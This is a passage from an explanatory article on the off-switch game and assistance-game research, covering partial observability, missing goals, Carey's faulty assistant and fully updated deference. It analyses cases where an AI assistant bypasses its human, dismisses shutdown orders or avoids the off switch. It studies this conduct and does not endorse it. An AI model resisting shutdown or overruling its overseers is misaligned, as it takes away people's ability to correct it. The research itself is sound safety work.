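σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrides).

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow the plan when the plan is slightly better. Overriding means choosing differently from what the assistant would have done alone. The first term is what the pair gains because the human's choice depends on the plan's value, and the second is what they would lose if the switch were flipped at random. With a perfect human and a mean of 1, the net gain from deferring is about 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.08 when σ is 1, and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the assistant's choice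 depends on five statistics.

Sometimes the assistant should overrule the human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what to do and the toddler is likely to choose badly. But an assistant that is mistakenly confident would use the same reasoning to overrule a sensible adult.

Designers cannot solve the problem of wrongful overruling just by making the assistant more uncertain about what the human wants. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it more uncertainty than the evidence justified, it had a stronger reason to wait for the human, but the pair received less reward. The loss grew with the number of actions the assistant could choose from, because an assistant with no idea what the human wants cannot propose a sensible plan.

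### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in their partially observable version, where the assistant may deny even a perfectly rational human a veto.

In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. Neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

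| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human allows it. The pair earns (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that a request means modern code, and allows it only on version 2.0. The pair earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most they can get. The assistant bypasses the human because a human on version 1.0 would have stopped legacy code that works. If the assistant could tell the human the type of code, it could always wait, and the pair would earn 2.

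The assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, even when neither knows the whole situation. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues found that when each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

They showed this with three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code:

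| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits, and the pair earns 1 on average. If the human can see the whole number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and waits only with type B, and the pair averages 4/3. With type B, the human allows the code on version 1.1, where it earns 3, and stops it on version 1.0, where it would lose 5. If the assistant also asked about type A, the human would stop that code on version 1.0 too, although it would earn 1 there, and the average would fall to 7/6.

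Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant that could tell whether a program had few, some or many bugs deferred when there were few or some. When it could no longer tell "some" from "many", it deferred only when there were few.

Even letting the assistant send a message can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed a game in which the assistant sees one of three things, two of them rare. If it can't communicate, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it waits only in the rare cases, uses the message to say which one has occurred, and acts alone the rest of the time. If each rare case has a 1% probability, the assistant waits only 2% of the time. With three messages, it can report everything it sees and can go back to always waiting.

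In all these examples, letting the players see or say more never lowers the reward, so a human might be happy to give up the veto. Garber and colleagues reply that the reward in a model may leave out things the human cares about, which makes it worrying if an assistant bypasses the human to increase that reward. Their examples also assume one round, free feedback and a rational human, and do not show how often such situations arise in practice. However, better information can reduce deference even when the human does not know the assistant's policy and infers nothing from being asked.

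### When the true goal is missing

Everything so far assumes that the assistant's model is right. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human gives an order at each step, and the assistant either follows it or does something it thinks the human would like better. If its model is accurate, the best assistant does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and it obeys every order only if the human never errs.

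The result changes when the assistant does not know about something the human cares about. Suppose an assistant that books hotels believes people care only about a low price and a short walk. Its user passes over a noisy hotel and orders a room in one that is more expensive and further away, because it is quiet. The noisy hotel looks better to the assistant however it weighs price against distance, so it concludes that the user has made a mistake and books the noisy hotel instead. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant which infers a goal and acts on it will follow an order only if some goal it considers possible would justify that order.

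In simulations by Milli and colleagues, each option had several features, and the human's goal was a set of weights on them. An assistant missing some of these features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. An assistant with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the right features, but still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the assistant too many features rather than too few.

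Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a single programming error can have the same effect. In his example, the hidden goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A plan is worth 2 − 52θ, so it earns 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. A safe alternative always earns 1. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the assistant's program makes it calculate the plan's worth as 2 + 52θ.

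The faulty assistant expects the plan to earn either 2 or 54, so it prefers the plan whatever it believes about θ. The human can object, but nothing the human does will make the assistant prefer the safe alternative. In the 5% of cases where the program is faulty and θ is 1, the pair loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome earns more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

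A shutdown order does not help if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey. Shutting down earns 0, which the faulty assistant considers worse than continuing under either goal, so it dismisses the order as a mistake. The off-switch theorem does not apply because it requires the assistant's beliefs about the reward to be correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. If the prior assigns zero probability to every goal under which the plan is harmful, the human's protests cannot convince the assistant that the plan is harmful.

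In the block game, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found that an assistant can be impossible to correct if it interprets the human's actions literally, even if the right goal is among those it considers.

### When the assistant misjudges human error

An assistant also needs to know how often the human errs. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that its user wants tea, and the user orders coffee. If it thinks the user presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the probability that the user wants coffee rises to 68%, and it brings coffee. If it thinks the error rate is 20%, the probability rises only to 31%, and it brings tea. An assistant that assumes 20% when the true rate is 5% will usually be wrong to overrule the order, and one that assumes 5% when the true rate is 20% will usually be wrong to follow it.

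Milli and colleagues found a simpler rule that does not depend on the assumed error rate. The assistant ignores its prior and adopts the single goal that makes the human's orders most likely. In the tea example, this assistant brings coffee whether it assumes an error rate of 5% or 20%. It also follows the first order it receives whenever any goal on its list would justify that order. The drawback of ignoring the prior is that the assistant brings coffee even when the order was probably a slip.

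The proof covers only the random errors of the Boltzmann model. A person with a consistent bias repeats the same mistake, and an assistant following the rule will interpret that pattern as a preference.

### Noticing that no goal fits

An assistant might guard against a bad model by checking whether the model explains what the human does. In one version, Milli and colleagues had the assistant obey its first ten orders unconditionally, then work out how many it would have obeyed if each had been the first order it received. With the right features, that should be nearly all of them, so if the share was too low, the assistant kept obeying. In simulations, it did better than an assistant without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

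Carey gives an example of an assistant that passes such a test and still fails. Its program represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it cannot tell them apart. During the trial period, it sees the human choose "the action" every time and predicts this perfectly. When the trial period ends, it always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the assistant will never shut down.

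*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that can detect when none of the goals it considers explains the human's movement well. Most methods fix β, the human's reliability in the Boltzmann model, but this arm estimates β along with the goal. If a goal explains the movement well, the arm gives that goal a high probability with a high β. If no goal does, the arm estimates a low β for every goal, treats the movement as almost random, and hardly changes its belief about the goal.

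Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm's list of possible goals contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the arm inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the arm's confidence was low for every goal. But from a different starting position, some movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the arm confidently inferred the wrong goal from them.

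In a separate user study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. When they corrected something the arm's model did not include, the new method led to significantly less unwanted learning than a fixed β, and participants noticed the difference. When the model did include it, the two methods performed about equally well. However, participants did not rate the new method significantly higher for doing the task the way they wanted. A low β indicates that something is missing from the model but does not identify what it is.

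How an assistant responds to a misfit matters as much as whether it detects one. The assistant in Milli and colleagues' paper obeys, whereas the arm largely disregards the correction. Ignoring an unexplained push may be sensible when someone bumps into the arm by accident, but an assistant that ignored an unexplained order to shut down would repeat the failure in Carey's example. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask instead.

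The two remedies also conflict. A longer list of goals is more likely to contain the right one, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that happens to fit the evidence. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and see no solution except more varied evidence from the human. Their method also does not show whether low confidence comes from a missing goal or from a poor model of human error. Carey points out that no computer can reason about every possible world and every possible goal, so designers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors.

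Carey proposes a shutdown mechanism that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. In his example, hard-wiring the assistant to obey the shutdown order restores a good outcome. The human orders the safe alternative and shuts the assistant down if it disobeys. This earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

A faulty assistant may avoid situations where the human can order it to shut down. Rewarding it for shutting down makes a working assistant shut down as well. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing makes it indifferent between the two, but this works only if avoiding the shutdown button slightly reduces its reward, because a faulty assistant will avoid the button for even a small gain. Carey thinks that a small, verified shutdown module which the assistant has no reason to remove is feasible within an assistance game,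 but he did not construct one.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation, because an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. If the plan has a 60% chance of being good and the human errs 10% of the time, waiting for the human's decision is worth 5. If the assistant could instead disable the switch and study the human until it knew whether the plan was good, that would be worth 5.5, even after a loss of 0.5 in the process.

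*Problem of fully updated deference*, an undated article, turns this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) describes it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the approach of Russell's research group at Berkeley. The argument runs as follows:

1. The assistant defers because the human's choices tell it something about the goal.
2. If they do, the assistant can learn the goal by observing the human.
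3. Once it has learned all it can, further choices by the human tell it nothing new, so it no longer has a reason to defer.
4. An assistant that foresees this may resist shutdown already, so that it can pursue the goal later.

The article considers making the assistant believe that it cannot learn the goal from human behaviour, but the assistant would then have no reason to think that the human's decisions were good, and so no reason to defer. Leaving it with uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not help either, because it would maximize the average over the remaining possible goals, as if it had a fixed goal. Deference seems to require an assistant that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after taking that expectation into account, and the article only hints at how such reasoning might work.

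One response is to accept the conclusion but deny that it is a problem. An assistant that had correctly learned what a person wants would refuse to shut down only when refusing was better for that person, as with the car and the toddler. According to the article too, designers would not need to limit how fast the assistant learned if they could write down a prior that reliably led to the right goal.

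Its reply is that nobody knows how to write such a prior. If the prior is wrong, the assistant may gather all the available evidence and still settle on the wrong goal. It would then resist correction, including attempts to change the prior. Carey's faulty assistant is a simple case, since perfect knowledge of θ would not have stopped it. The assistant's uncertainty protects people least when the model is wrong, which is when they most need an off switch.

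The two sides therefore agree about what would happen if the assistant's model were correct, but disagree about how much to rely on it being correct. The off-switch result gives an assistant a reason to defer when it still has much to learn and few ways to learn it except by asking. That reason weakens as the assistant gets better at learning from other sources, so it cannot replace a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the assistant believes.

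### People without a single fixed goal

Assistance games also assume that the human's goal assigns a value to every outcome. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that human values do not have this form. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights on these values for an assistant to estimate. Spizzirri adds that values can change their meaning as the assistant changes the world. For example, a user's consent may mean less once they have become attached to an assistant that benefits from being trusted.

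Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, connect this problem to the off switch. Suppose someone has to choose between a job near an ailing parent and a more interesting one abroad, and finds that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete. If an assistant keeps asking the person to choose, they may give different answers on different days.

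An assistant that assumes complete preferences treats these reversals as errors. In the table at the start of this section, a higher error rate makes waiting less valuable, so the assistant has less reason to defer to someone who was only facing a hard choice. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they cannot compare the options, and designing assistants to represent that answer. They note that the usual way of collecting preferences to train language models forces people to pick one of two responses.

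Spizzirri argues that incomplete preferences only postpone the difficulty. When the assistant finally acts, it has to use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask the human, and asking about every decision is impractical. But if the aim is only to keep the human in charge, the assistant should ask, and it can decide when to ask if it knows which options the person cannot compare. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed set of values is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside supervision.

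Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown orders strict priority over the task. The assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the order, and considers the task only to break ties. When nobody has given a shutdown order, it pursues the task as usual. Strict priority is needed because an assistant that simply maximizes total points will disobey whenever the task is worth more. If obeying is worth 100 points and finishing the task is worth 150, it will finish the task. Raising the value of obedience only helps until a more valuable task comes along.

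This deference does not depend on the assistant being uncertain, so learning more about the human would not remove it. But the assistant still has to recognize the order and know which actions would evade it, so Carey's assistant, which confused two actions, would fail here too. Benavoli and colleagues also say that the required preference, which depends on what the human has just said, is hard to learn from examples of human choices.
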